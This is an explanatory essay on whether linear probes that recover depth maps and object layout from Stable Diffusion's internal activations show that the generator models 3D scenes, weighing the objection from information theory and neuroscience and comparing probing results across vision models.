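# Does reading depth and layout from an image generator's activations show that it models the scene?

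## The disputed experiment: reading depth and layout from Stable Diffusion

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn text into pictures. They learn from flat images with captions, with no record of how far each object was from the camera. Yet most of their pictures look like views of a solid scene. For example, a road narrows toward the horizon, or a near car hides part of a far one. Researchers disagree about whether the network computes some internal description of the scene, including distances, or only reproduces regularities of flat images.

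Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, fitted a very simple predictor to Stable Diffusion's activations, the numbers the model computes in its intermediate layers. The predictor recovered a depth map of the picture and the outline of its main object. Some researchers take this often-cited result as evidence that the generator models a three-dimensional scene. Others object that any picture with perspective and shadows already contains this information, so any network that describes pictures well would pass the same test. The debate continues in *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026), which points out that researchers usually treat such a predictor's success as evidence of what a model represents, although the predictor may be picking up simple measurements of the image, such as how large each object appears and where its shadow falls.

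### Depth in a flat picture

A photograph does not fix the distances in the scene it shows, because a toy car close to the lens and a real car down the road can cover exactly the same pixels. Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, therefore call estimating depth from a single image heavily underconstrained. To do it, a person or a program has to combine clues in the picture with prior knowledge of the world.

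Vision scientists call these clues depth cues. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark built around six of them, all of which can appear in one street photograph. Cars farther along the road sit higher in the frame, closer to the horizon (elevation). A shadow shows where an object sits on the ground (light and shadow). A van that covers part of a shopfront must be in front of it (occlusion). The parallel kerbs converge in the picture (perspective). Of two adults of similar height, the one who appears half as tall is about twice as far away (size). Cobbles look finer and more crowded as they recede (texture gradient). Blur is another clue. Portrait photographers often blur the background, and Chen and colleagues noticed the same effect in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

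Ranftl and colleagues built MiDaS, a neural network that takes one picture and estimates relative inverse depth for every pixel. This is one divided by the distance, up to an unknown scale and shift. For example, objects at 1, 2 and 4 metres have inverse depths of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. MiDaS might output 10, 6 and 4, which are those values multiplied by 8 with 2 added. Larger numbers still mean nearer objects, and the gap between the first two numbers is still twice the gap between the last two, but the distances in metres can't be recovered from the output alone.

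This odd quantity is a result of the training data. Ranftl and colleagues mixed several sources, including 3D films, for which they did not know the spacing of the two cameras or the sideways shift that studios add in post-production. Their training procedure first brings the prediction and the label to a common scale and shift, then penalises only the remaining error. The values are accurate relative to each other but, according to *MiDaS v3.1* (2023), which describes a later release, "carry no metric meaning".

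### How Stable Diffusion makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One of its two main parts is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a small grid of numbers, the latent, and turn such a grid back into an image. In the version discussed here, a 512 × 512 pixel image with three colour values per pixel becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The compression drops fine detail that people hardly notice but keeps the spatial arrangement, so the top left of the latent still corresponds to the top left of the image.

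The other part is a network that removes noise from latents. During training, the developers take the latent of a real image, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount that depends on a time index $t$, and feed the resulting noisy latent $z_t$ to the network $\epsilon_\theta$, together with $t$ and an encoding $\tau(y)$ of the caption $y$. The network has to predict the noise, and its loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

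$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

No term in this formula refers to depth, objects or viewpoint. If the network computes anything like these, it does so because that helps it predict the noise.

Generation runs the process in reverse, starting from a latent of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the latent, and a fixed rule (the scheduler) uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent, which goes back into the network. Each pass is a denoising step. After the last step, the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels.

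The denoising network is a U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the grid in stages from 64 × 64 cells to 8 × 8, and its second half, the decoder, enlarges it again. The two halves of the autoencoder have the same names but are different networks. Along the way, cross-attention layers bring in the prompt, and self-attention layers update each cell with a weighted mixture of values from every cell in the grid, so a patch of road can take up information from the sky or from a car on the far side of the picture. Each self-attention layer outputs a grid with a list of several hundred numbers in each cell.

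Chen and colleagues worked with these self-attention outputs. In a preliminary comparison they had also tried the convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring cells, and got generally weaker results. The convolutional layers improved only after the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, where a small neighbourhood covers much of the picture. There are 16 self-attention layers:

| Part of the U-Net | Self-attention layers | Cells in the grid | Numbers per cell |
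|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, block 1 | 2 | 64 × 64 | 320 |
| Encoder, block 2 | 2 | 32 × 32 | 640 |
| Encoder, block 3 | 2 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 |
| Decoder, block 2 | 3 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 |
| Decoder, block 3 | 3 | 32 × 32 | 640 |
| Decoder, block 4 | 3 | 64 × 64 | 320 |

### What a linear probe measures

The experiment's predictor is a linear probe, a tool that goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). A researcher freezes a trained network, records the activations $h$ of one layer for many inputs, and trains a linear map to predict some label from them. For a choice among several classes, the probe is $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe never alters the network, and Alain and Bengio compared it to a thermometer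 that can be held against many different places.

A linear probe's accuracy measures how directly a layer represents a property, not how much information the layer contains. A layer computed from the one before it cannot add information about the input, yet probes usually do better on later layers. Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to name the object in a photograph. The probe was wrong 99 per cent of the time on the raw pixels and 31 per cent of the time on the last probed layer. The pixels already determined the answer, but a weighted sum of them could not recover it. A good score shows that a linear map can decode the property from that layer, and any further claim needs more argument.

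### Pictures, labels and probes

Chen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that is now several generations old. They avoided the next major version because its developers had built in depth as an extra input. They generated 1,000 images, each in 15 denoising steps from a different prompt and different starting noise. The prompts came from LAION-Aesthetics, the collection of captioned web images that the developers had used to fine-tune the model.

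A generated picture has no true depth because there was never a scene in front of a camera. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two existing networks on the finished pictures and used the outputs as substitute labels, called pseudo-labels. MiDaS supplied a map of relative inverse depth. The layout labels came from TRACER, which Lee, Shin and Han (2021) designed for salient-object detection, the task of marking the pixels that belong to whatever stands out most in a picture. TRACER outputs a mask that marks every pixel as either object or background. Chen and colleagues call this "binary depth", but "layout" is a safer term because the mask records where the main object lies in the frame and contains no distances.

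Chen and colleagues kept 617 of the 1,000 pictures. They went through the set by hand and removed sexual and violent images. They removed about a tenth because objects in them were corrupted or distorted, and reasonably argued that depth estimators trained on natural photographs cannot handle such pictures. They also removed images without what they call "the depth concept", such as black-and-white comic art. Finally, they removed every picture in which TRACER found no salient object. They do not give a count for each rule.

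All of these rules except the first favour pictures with a clear main object and enough depth cues for the labelling networks to work with. The prompts may have favoured such pictures too. Two that Chen and colleagues show on their project page, "Southern living container plants" and "Elissa Leather Chain Strap Shoulder Bag", read like shop listings and call for one thing in front of a backdrop. Some filtering was unavoidable, since a probe needs a usable label. But the scores that follow describe pictures with plain depth cues and an obvious subject, which make an easier sample than the generator's output as a whole. These are also the pictures to which the objection applies most strongly.

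Chen and colleagues put 246 of the remaining pictures into a training set and 371 into a test set. For every self-attention layer $l$ and every denoising step $t$ they recorded the activations $a_{l,t}$ and trained a separate probe, which makes 16 × 15 = 240 probes for depth and as many again for layout. The depth probe is

$$\hat d = \mathrm{Interp}(W\,a_{l,t})$$

For each cell of the grid, the probe multiplies its activations by the weights $W$ and adds up the results to get one number. The function Interp then enlarges the coarse map to 512 × 512 pixels, so that the Huber loss can compare it with the MiDaS map pixel by pixel during training. This loss grows with the square of small errors and only in proportion to large ones. The layout probe computes two sums per cell, one for "object" and one for "background", and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

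The probes are small. On a 16 × 16 layer, the depth probe has 1,280 weights and is trained on 246 pictures with 256 cells each. That gives about 63,000 examples, although neighbouring cells in a picture are far from independent. The probe applies the same weights to every cell and receives only that cell's activations, without its coordinates, so any wider context in the output must come from the network's own computation.

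### The scores

Chen and colleagues scored the layout probes with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two masks overlap. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so it is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not overlap. If TRACER and the probe each mark 20 of a picture's 100 squares as the object, and 17 of these coincide, Dice is 2 × 17 / (20 + 20) = 0.85. A predictor that labels the whole picture as object would get 0.40 when the object fills a quarter of the frame.

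At the last denoising step, the layout probes on the decoder's self-attention layers reached an average Dice of 0.85, which is a good segmentation. The examples in the paper include human limbs and chair legs, which a 32 × 32 grid might be expected to lose. Scores climbed steeply over the first five steps and changed little afterwards, though a picture decoded at those early steps still looked like noise to a person.

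The measure for depth is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across pixels. Lower is better. Suppose four pixels have labels of 1.0, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and predictions of 1.2, 0.8, 2.4 and 2.2. The errors are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Their squares average 0.22, mostly because of the last pixel, and the square root of that is 0.47.

The depth probes reached an RMSE of 0.47 at the last step, though one caption in the paper gives 0.50 for the same test set. The 0.47 seems to come from a single good layer. In a separate comparison, the RMSE was 0.474 for the first layer of the decoder's 16 × 16 block, 0.485 and 0.522 for its two neighbours, and 0.594 for the 8 × 8 bottleneck.

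The RMSE of 0.47 is hard to interpret on its own, because relative inverse depth has no unit and Chen and colleagues do not state how they scaled the maps. If they rescaled them to a standard deviation of one, a probe that output the average everywhere would score about 1, and an RMSE of 0.47 would leave roughly 22 per cent of the variation unexplained. The 0.95 that they got from an untrained copy of the network is consistent with this scaling, but the scaling remains a guess.

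*From Pixels to Pictures*, a student project by Kulkarni, Tsai and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, repeated the probing with Stable Diffusion v1.4, MiDaS and TRACER. This second team settled on one layer in the last decoder block, where the grid has 64 × 64 cells. Their Dice was again 0.85. For depth they report a rank correlation of 0.71, a score that does not depend on units. A score of 1 would mean that the probe ranks all pixels from far to near in the same order as MiDaS, so 0.71 is a decent ordering with many mistakes. They also used 617 pictures, very likely the same ones, so the agreement suggests that the method is reproducible but adds little evidence about other pictures. They also probed for shading, using labels from a third existing network, and got a rank correlation of 0.62.

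### From a score to a scene

Chen and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion, though trained on flat images, contains "an internal linear representation related to scene geometry". In the introduction they go further and count the result as evidence that neural networks learn world models, meaning internal models of whatever produced their training data, when they learn to synthesise images. On the project page they ask more bluntly whether the generator can "see" past the flat grid of pixels and tell the depth of objects, and they answer that it seems so.

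They acknowledge that a high probing score shows a correlation between the activations and the picture's depth, but not whether the activations help produce that depth. They therefore also edited the activations during generation, and report that the pictures changed to match the edits.

Later work tends to summarize the probing result briefly. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) describes it as linear probes revealing scene geometry, such as depth, in image generators, but notes that a probe measures what a fixed readout can decode, not what a model uses. The wider question has also become practical. *WorldAgents* (2026) examines whether image generators trained on flat pictures already have the capabilities of a 3D world model, because a generator that did could build 3D scenes without 3D training data.

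Some proponents online go further and claim that a generator turns the prompt into an internal three-dimensional scene and then, in effect, renders a picture of it. They rely mainly on two arguments. The first is that a simple predictor can recover depth from the activations. The second is that a network with a limited number of weights has to reproduce an enormous variety of images, so it would do better to encode rules of geometry than to store every case. They concede that there is little concrete evidence for the whole claim. The second argument does give a reason to expect some geometry inside a good generator, but it does not show how much, and learning two-dimensional regularities about horizons, shadows and relative size would also save a great deal of storage.

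In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of how linguists and language researchers use the method, Belinkov (2021) describes how easily such steps are conflated. Researchers have taken a good probing score as a sign of the quality of a representation, of how readable or extractable a property is, and sometimes of how the network does its own job, often without defining any of these. Belinkov writes that early work "has largely taken for granted" the question of whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

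The argument that Stable Diffusion models the scene has three steps. First, a linear map recovers depth and layout from the activations, and does much worse on an untrained copy of the network, so training must have put a representation of depth and layout there. Second, editing that representation changes the picture, so the generator relies on it. Third, a generator that relies on a representation of depth models the scene, at least in part. Chen and colleagues go about as far as the second step, with the cautious phrase "related to", while the stronger claim about an internal scene needs the third. The objection is to the first step. MiDaS and TRACER computed every label using only the finished picture, so the picture alone determines whatever the probes learned to predict.

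## The objection, premise by premise

Because MiDaS and TRACER worked from the finished picture alone, a probe that reproduces their output may show only that the activations carry the picture. Written out for depth, the objection has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The finished picture contains depth cues.
2. A program can compute a depth map from those cues.
3. The activations determine the picture.
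4. So a program could compute the depth map from the activations.
5. So decoding depth from the activations shows nothing special about the generator.

The argument for layout is the same, with TRACER's mask in place of the depth map.

### What the picture determines

Premise 1 holds for the pictures in the experiment, which Chen and colleagues had filtered to satisfy it, but it would not hold for everything Stable Diffusion can draw.

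Premise 2 is stronger than it looks. Let $x$ be the finished picture and $g$ the depth estimator, MiDaS. The label for each picture is $d = g(x)$, so the picture fixes the label completely, whatever cues it contains. Even if MiDaS produced a meaningless map for an abstract pattern, that map would still be a function of the pattern. A picture doesn't fix real distances in this way, since a toy car and a real car can produce the same photograph. But MiDaS also applies what it learned from films and depth measurements, which isn't in the picture, so getting the label from the pixels requires $g$ or something that works like it.

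Premise 3 is not strictly true of a single layer, because one layer's activations are only part of what produces the next latent. The U-Net sends some of its encoder's outputs directly to the decoder, skipping the layers in between, and the scheduler combines the resulting noise estimate with the current latent. Every probed layer is large enough to hold the whole picture. Even the smallest, the 8 × 8 bottleneck, has 81,920 numbers, five times as many as the latent, but that does not prove that the picture can be recovered from them.

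The objection can do without this premise, because the activations and the picture have a common source. Chen and colleagues started each picture from a prompt $y$ and a grid of random numbers $z_T$, the starting noise, and used a linear multi-step scheduler. This kind of scheduler combines the current noise estimate with those from a few previous steps, and adds no new randomness. The autoencoder adds none either. The same noise and prompt therefore always give the same picture, and the whole process is one fixed function $G$:

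$$x = G(z_T, y), \qquad d = g(x) = g(G(z_T, y))$$

The activations of layer $l$ at step $t$ are likewise a fixed function of $z_T$ and $y$.

An unrestricted probe, one that may compute anything, could recover the depth map from the starting noise and the prompt, before the network has run. It could contain copies of Stable Diffusion and MiDaS, generate the image with the first, and estimate its depth with the second. Its score would be perfect, yet nobody would conclude that the noise and the prompt model the distances in the scene.

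This derivation depends on the sampler. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, and with one of those the activations at step 5 could not determine the final picture, because noise added later also shapes it. Even the best possible probe would make some errors at early steps.

### Why processing cannot add information

A general theorem lies behind the example. The mutual information $I(d; c)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $c$ reduces the uncertainty about $d$. Alain and Bengio use a photograph of the savannah as their illustration. Whether it shows a lion is a yes-or-no question, so the photograph holds at most one bit about the answer. The data-processing inequality states that if a program computes $b$ from $c$ alone, then

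$$I(d; b) \le I(d; c)$$

Processing can lose information about $d$ but can never add any. At each denoising step the network computes its activations from the current latent $z_t$ and the prompt. Both of these in turn come from the starting noise and the prompt, so

$$I(d;\, a_{l,t}) \;\le\; I(d;\, z_t, y) \;\le\; I(d;\, z_T, y) = H(d)$$

$H(d)$ is the total uncertainty about the depth map before any observation. The final equality holds because the noise and the prompt determine the map. No layer, at any step, carries more information about depth than the noise and the prompt do together.

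Chen and colleagues' linear probes must have measured something other than information in this sense, because their scores climbed steeply over the first five denoising steps, while the information in the state of the whole process cannot rise from one step to the next. If probes did measure information in this sense, probing a generator for depth would be pointless, since we would know the answer in advance. Alain and Bengio also distinguish information from what probes measure, by printing a photograph of a lion beside a hex dump of the same image, a page of letters and digits that lists the file's contents. The dump holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

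### The same argument about language models

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the closest published form of the objection. It concerns BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Researchers had trained probes to predict from such a list whether, for example, "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Many of them preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues proposed that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the list and the property being predicted. By that definition, preferring simple probes is a mistake, because the most accurate probe always gives the tightest estimate.

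The definition has an awkward consequence. Two different sentences almost never receive exactly the same numbers from BERT, so a function that turns the numbers back into the sentence must exist. If $S$ is the sentence and $C$ the part of speech of one of its words, applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

$$I(C;S) \ge I(C;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(C;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(C;S)$$

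The first and last terms are equal, so all of them are. BERT's output therefore holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in it "nonsensical" when understood as a search for information. Replacing the sentence with a picture and the part of speech with a depth map gives nearly the objection to Chen and colleagues. But BERT receives a finished sentence, whereas Stable Diffusion has to produce its picture. The deterministic scheduler makes this difference irrelevant, but only for a probe that may compute anything.

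An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows how far real probes are from this ideal. Across eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39. In Turkish, fastText did better, with 0.23 bits left compared with 0.36 for BERT, and BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In theory, BERT should always do at least as well, because its output determines the word and the word determines the fastText list. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the reversals to limited training data, from which a probe cannot learn every function that exists in theory.

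So even in a study designed to measure information, the scores depended on how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction properly. They warn that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a network with one hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough.

### Usable information

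*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed one such definition. It starts with the example of an army that intercepts encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, which assumes unlimited computation, the messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans, because someone with enough computing power could decrypt them. But they are almost useless to an analyst who cannot break the code.

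Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each predictor $f$ takes an observation $x$ and gives a probability for every possible value of the target $y$. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best predictor in the set, where the penalty is large if the predictor gave a low probability to the true value:

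$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

The usable information is the amount by which the observation lowers that penalty, compared with having no observation at all (written $\varnothing$):

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information, and processing can never increase it. If $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller, processing can increase it, as decryption does for the analyst. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) rejects that description because the processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since on both accounts a computation can make unusable information usable to an observer.

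Xu and colleagues prove that when $\mathcal{V}$ consists of linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread around each prediction, the usable information equals the variance that the best linear predictor explains. If the depth maps in the disputed experiment by Chen and colleagues have a standard deviation of one, as their scores suggest, a linear probe explains about 78 per cent of the variance in depth on the trained network and about 10 per cent on the untrained copy. These figures are approximate, partly because they rest on that assumption and partly because Chen and colleagues trained with the Huber loss instead of squared error. Still, the gain in usable information is large, and the derivation from deterministic sampling does not explain it.

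Step 5 therefore does not follow from step 4. According to step 4, some function from the activations to the depth map exists. The experiment found that a very simple function, a single weighted sum for each patch, closely approximates the depth map. It also matters that Chen and colleagues needed fewer than 250 pictures to find this function. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) bases its measure of extractability on a limit on the data, not on the form of the probe, and this measure, too, can rise with processing.

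Usable information is always relative to an observer, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) stresses, so the choice of a linear observer needs justifying. The usual justification is that the next stage of processing could extract the property in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make this argument for neurons: if a weighted sum recovers a property from a pattern of brain activity, a single neuron that receives the pattern could recover it too. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit". The justification also applies to Stable Diffusion, because the next layer begins, after a rescaling, with weighted sums of each cell's numbers. It applies less well to nonlinear probes, which can do more of the computation themselves. Chen and colleagues point out that Kim and colleagues had found depth in another diffusion model only with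 small nonlinear networks, and present their own linear result as the simpler finding.

In his review, Belinkov similarly thinks it is difficult to judge a representation's quality in absolute terms from a probe's score, but he accepts relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted. Researchers should therefore set upper and lower bounds for the score. For the depth probes, the upper bound is trivial because MiDaS reproduces its own maps without error. The lower bounds are harder to choose, and most of the dispute is about them.

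### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had this argument before researchers began to probe image generators. They scan activity in a region of a person's brain, train a linear classifier to tell from the scan what the person was looking at, and often infer that the region represents whatever the classifier can tell apart. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false.

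They reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum as follows. If a region represents something, that information must be decodable from its activity. Brain regions probably extract information from one another by something like weighted sums. A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum, so it can stand in for the brain's own decoding. Whatever it extracts is therefore in a format that the brain can use, and so the brain represents it. The justification for linear probes is the same up to the claim that the system could use the information, but this argument goes on to conclude that the system represents it.

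Ritchie and colleagues reject the idea that a classifier can stand in for the brain. Linear classifiers, they write, are "informationally greedy", because they exploit any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it too. Most neurons in the area known as V5 or MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet Seymour and colleagues, whom they cite, decoded the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and 65 per cent from V5. Classifiers can also miss information that the brain represents. In macaque monkeys, single neurons in one set of face-sensitive patches strongly represent whose face the animal sees, but classifiers trained on scans of those patches could not recover it.

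Part of this criticism does not apply to Stable Diffusion. A brain scanner measures blood oxygen in blocks of tissue more than two millimetres across, and some of the odd results probably come from that blurring, whereas researchers can record every activation of a network exactly. But a classifier can still use any pattern that helps it predict depth. Some combination of the 1,280 numbers in a cell may track a quantity that only correlates with depth in ordinary pictures, such as how high the patch sits in the frame. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* illustrates the problem with a simulation that decodes the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. The decoding works because a systematic mapping connects the two systems, although they write numbers differently.

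The retina shows why decodability alone proves little. Ritchie and colleagues quote the neuroscientist David Cox, who says that the retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that send the eye's signals to the brain, contain all the information that the visual system can act on. Anything a person can tell by looking, including whether an animal is a cat or a dog, can therefore in principle be decoded from the retina. Yet few would say that the retina represents cats and dogs. In Cox's view, the retina has this information but not in the right format.

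For objects, linear probes roughly match most people's judgment of which stages of vision represent them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas expect that a linear classifier could use retinal activity to tell a particular photograph of a cat from a particular photograph of a dog, because any two images produce different patterns. It would fail on new cats and dogs, whose retinal patterns are too entangled for it to separate. According to *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells*, object identity becomes linearly decodable in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Chen and colleagues' probes pass the corresponding test, since they work on new pictures made from other prompts.

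*High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* reports that a linear decoder can follow the position of a moving bar from the activity of retinal neurons. Linear decodability therefore does not always indicate late or sophisticated processing, and it matters whether depth and layout are more like an object category such as "dog" or more like the position of a bar. The layout mask records where something conspicuous lies in the frame, which seems closer to the bar. Depth falls somewhere in between. Some of it follows from where a patch sits in the picture, but some requires recognising that a pale strip is a distant hill and not a low wall.

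Some neuroscientists would also ask whether the decoded information predicts what the person does next. Ritchie and colleagues consider a bare correlation with behaviour insufficient, because a brain region may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format that the brain never uses. The same concern applies to the image generator. Its behaviour is the picture it produces, and the depth label is a property of that picture, so the probes already predict behaviour from an internal state. For Ritchie and colleagues, a state counts as a representation only if it also plays a role in the system because of the information it carries.

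### Presence, comparison and use

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this problem among the common faults of work on neural networks. Researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another. In the paper's example, they take the fact that a concept can be linearly decoded as evidence that the network computes it. Step 5 of the objection is similarly vague, because "nothing special" can mean three different things.

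According to the presence version, decoding succeeds because the picture determines the depth and layout. This is correct for an unrestricted probe, as the derivation from the starting noise shows. For a linear probe it can be tested. If it is right, the same probe should do about as well on what the network receives (pixels, latents or the bare position of each patch) as on what it computes. The gap between the trained and untrained copies counts against this, but the untrained copy is only one possible baseline. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that their probes had memorised where objects lie, but they report no probe fitted to position alone, and over flat ground a patch's height in the frame predicts much of its inverse depth. Shuffling the labels can show how much a probe memorises, but it does not remove a real correlation like this one. Successful decoding at an early step,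 when a depth estimator still fails on the noisy picture, would be evidence against the presence version.

The comparison version is that decoding would succeed in any well-trained image network. An untrained control can't test this, because the claim is about training in general. The test is to fit the same probe, on the same pictures and labels, to networks that don't generate images, such as classifiers. If the probe does as well on them, the result gives no reason to credit the generator with more than a classifier has. The generator might still model the scene, since all good image networks might do so, but proponents could no longer argue that making pictures is what produces the model. If the probe does better on the generator, researchers would still have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the generator's size or training data.

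The use version accepts that depth is easy to read from the activations but denies that this shows the generator relies on it. Belinkov's review gives good reason to take this seriously. He and two colleagues trained language models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Intervention experiments on language models have had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, which suggests that it used the information the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property that probes predicted well did not reliably cause a large loss in performance.

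Testing whether Stable Diffusion uses the depth decoded from its activations requires editing that depth while the picture is forming. If the model uses it, the depth in the finished picture should change as the edit specifies, the rest should stay recognisably the same, and edits of equal size in unrelated directions should not have the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a network may compensate for a removed component through a redundant pathway, so an edit without effect does not prove disuse. The paper also surveys edits that worked by activating pathways other than the one under study. An edit that pushes an object back may also act through something that usually accompanies distance, such as blur or apparent size, so a test of reliance on depth has to separate depth from its cues.

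## Is depth decodable from every good image model?

Several groups have tested the comparison version of the objection by fitting the same kind of probe to many networks, using real photographs. Because the generator did not make these photographs, the researchers compress each one into a latent, add noise as in training, run the denoising network once and record its activations. The amount of noise increases with the timestep, a number between 0 and 1,000.

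### Yes-or-no questions about two regions

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) posed seven questions about pairs of regions in annotated photographs. They averaged the network's activations over each region into one vector, then gave a linear classifier only the difference between the two vectors. They trained the classifier on 400 photographs per question and used another 100 to choose the best layer, timestep and regularisation strength (a setting that limits overfitting). They then tested that combination on up to 1,000 new photographs.

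They compared Stable Diffusion with four other networks. OpenCLIP learned to match images with captions from LAION, the web collection that Stable Diffusion also learned from. DINOv1 and DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, partly by producing similar outputs for different crops of the same image. VQGAN is an older image generator. Each score is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50.

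| Question about regions A and B | OpenCLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 | VQGAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are they on the same plane? | 92.3 | 91.4 | 94.5 | 81.3 | 96.3 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 71.8 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 62.0 | 86.0 |
| Are they the same material? | 78.7 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 83.6 |
| Does B support A? | 90.6 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Is one the other's shadow? | 94.9 | 92.2 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 95.4 |
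| Are they parts of one object, separated by something in front? | 81.2 | 79.9 | 84.4 | 78.4 | 84.8 |
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.2 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 99.6 |

Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 scored higher than the other three models on every question. They scored about the same as each other except on the two questions about planes, where Stable Diffusion was clearly ahead. VQGAN also generates images but scored lowest on every question, so learning to generate images does not guarantee a good score. Nor is it necessary, since DINOv2 scored well without learning to generate images.

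The depth question hardly distinguishes the networks, since four of the five score above 97. Zhan and colleagues used only pairs in which one region was, on average, more than 1.2 times as far away as the other, because people also struggle to judge smaller differences. Averaging depth over a region also removes any detail inside it.

For all seven questions, Stable Diffusion's best layer was in the second of the decoder's four stages, where Chen and colleagues also found their best depth probe. The best timestep ranged from 20 for material to 360 for the same-plane question, and was 60 for depth. The classifier therefore worked best when the network received a nearly clean photograph, so these scores are little evidence of what the activations contain while a picture is still mostly noise.

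### Full depth maps

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) required their probes to output a distance for every pixel and, in a second test, the surface normal, which is the direction the visible surface faces. They set this harder task partly because a network may answer yes-or-no questions from knowing what the objects are, since a cupboard, for example, usually stands behind a chair.

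El Banani and colleagues saw no reason why a network should encode 3D properties linearly, or all in one layer, so their probe was a small nonlinear convolutional network that combines activations from several layers. It can compute more of the depth estimate itself than Chen and colleagues' weighted sums could. They tested 26 frozen networks on indoor photographs with distances from a depth camera (the NYUv2 dataset) and on photographs of single objects (NAVI), whose depths they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows a selection, ordered by error on indoor depth. Most of the networks are similar in size, but MiDaS is larger and Stable Diffusion's U-Net is larger still.

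| Network | What it learned to do | Depth error, indoor scenes (metres) | Depth error, objects (0–1 scale) | Indoor normals within 11.25° (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | match views of unlabelled images | 0.331 | 0.076 | 62.0 |
| DeiT III | classify photographs | 0.424 | 0.096 | 39.6 |
| iBOT | match views, fill in masked features | 0.464 | 0.103 | 52.6 |
| CLIP, convolutional | match images and captions | 0.478 | 0.121 | 45.5 |
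| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | generate images from text | 0.480 | 0.109 | 58.3 |
| MiDaS | estimate relative depth | 0.530 | 0.100 | 49.6 |
| MAE | fill in masked pixels | 0.660 | 0.157 | 44.6 |
| SigLIP | match images and captions | 0.719 | 0.157 | 30.7 |
| CLIP, transformer | match images and captions | 0.945 | 0.199 | 28.9 |

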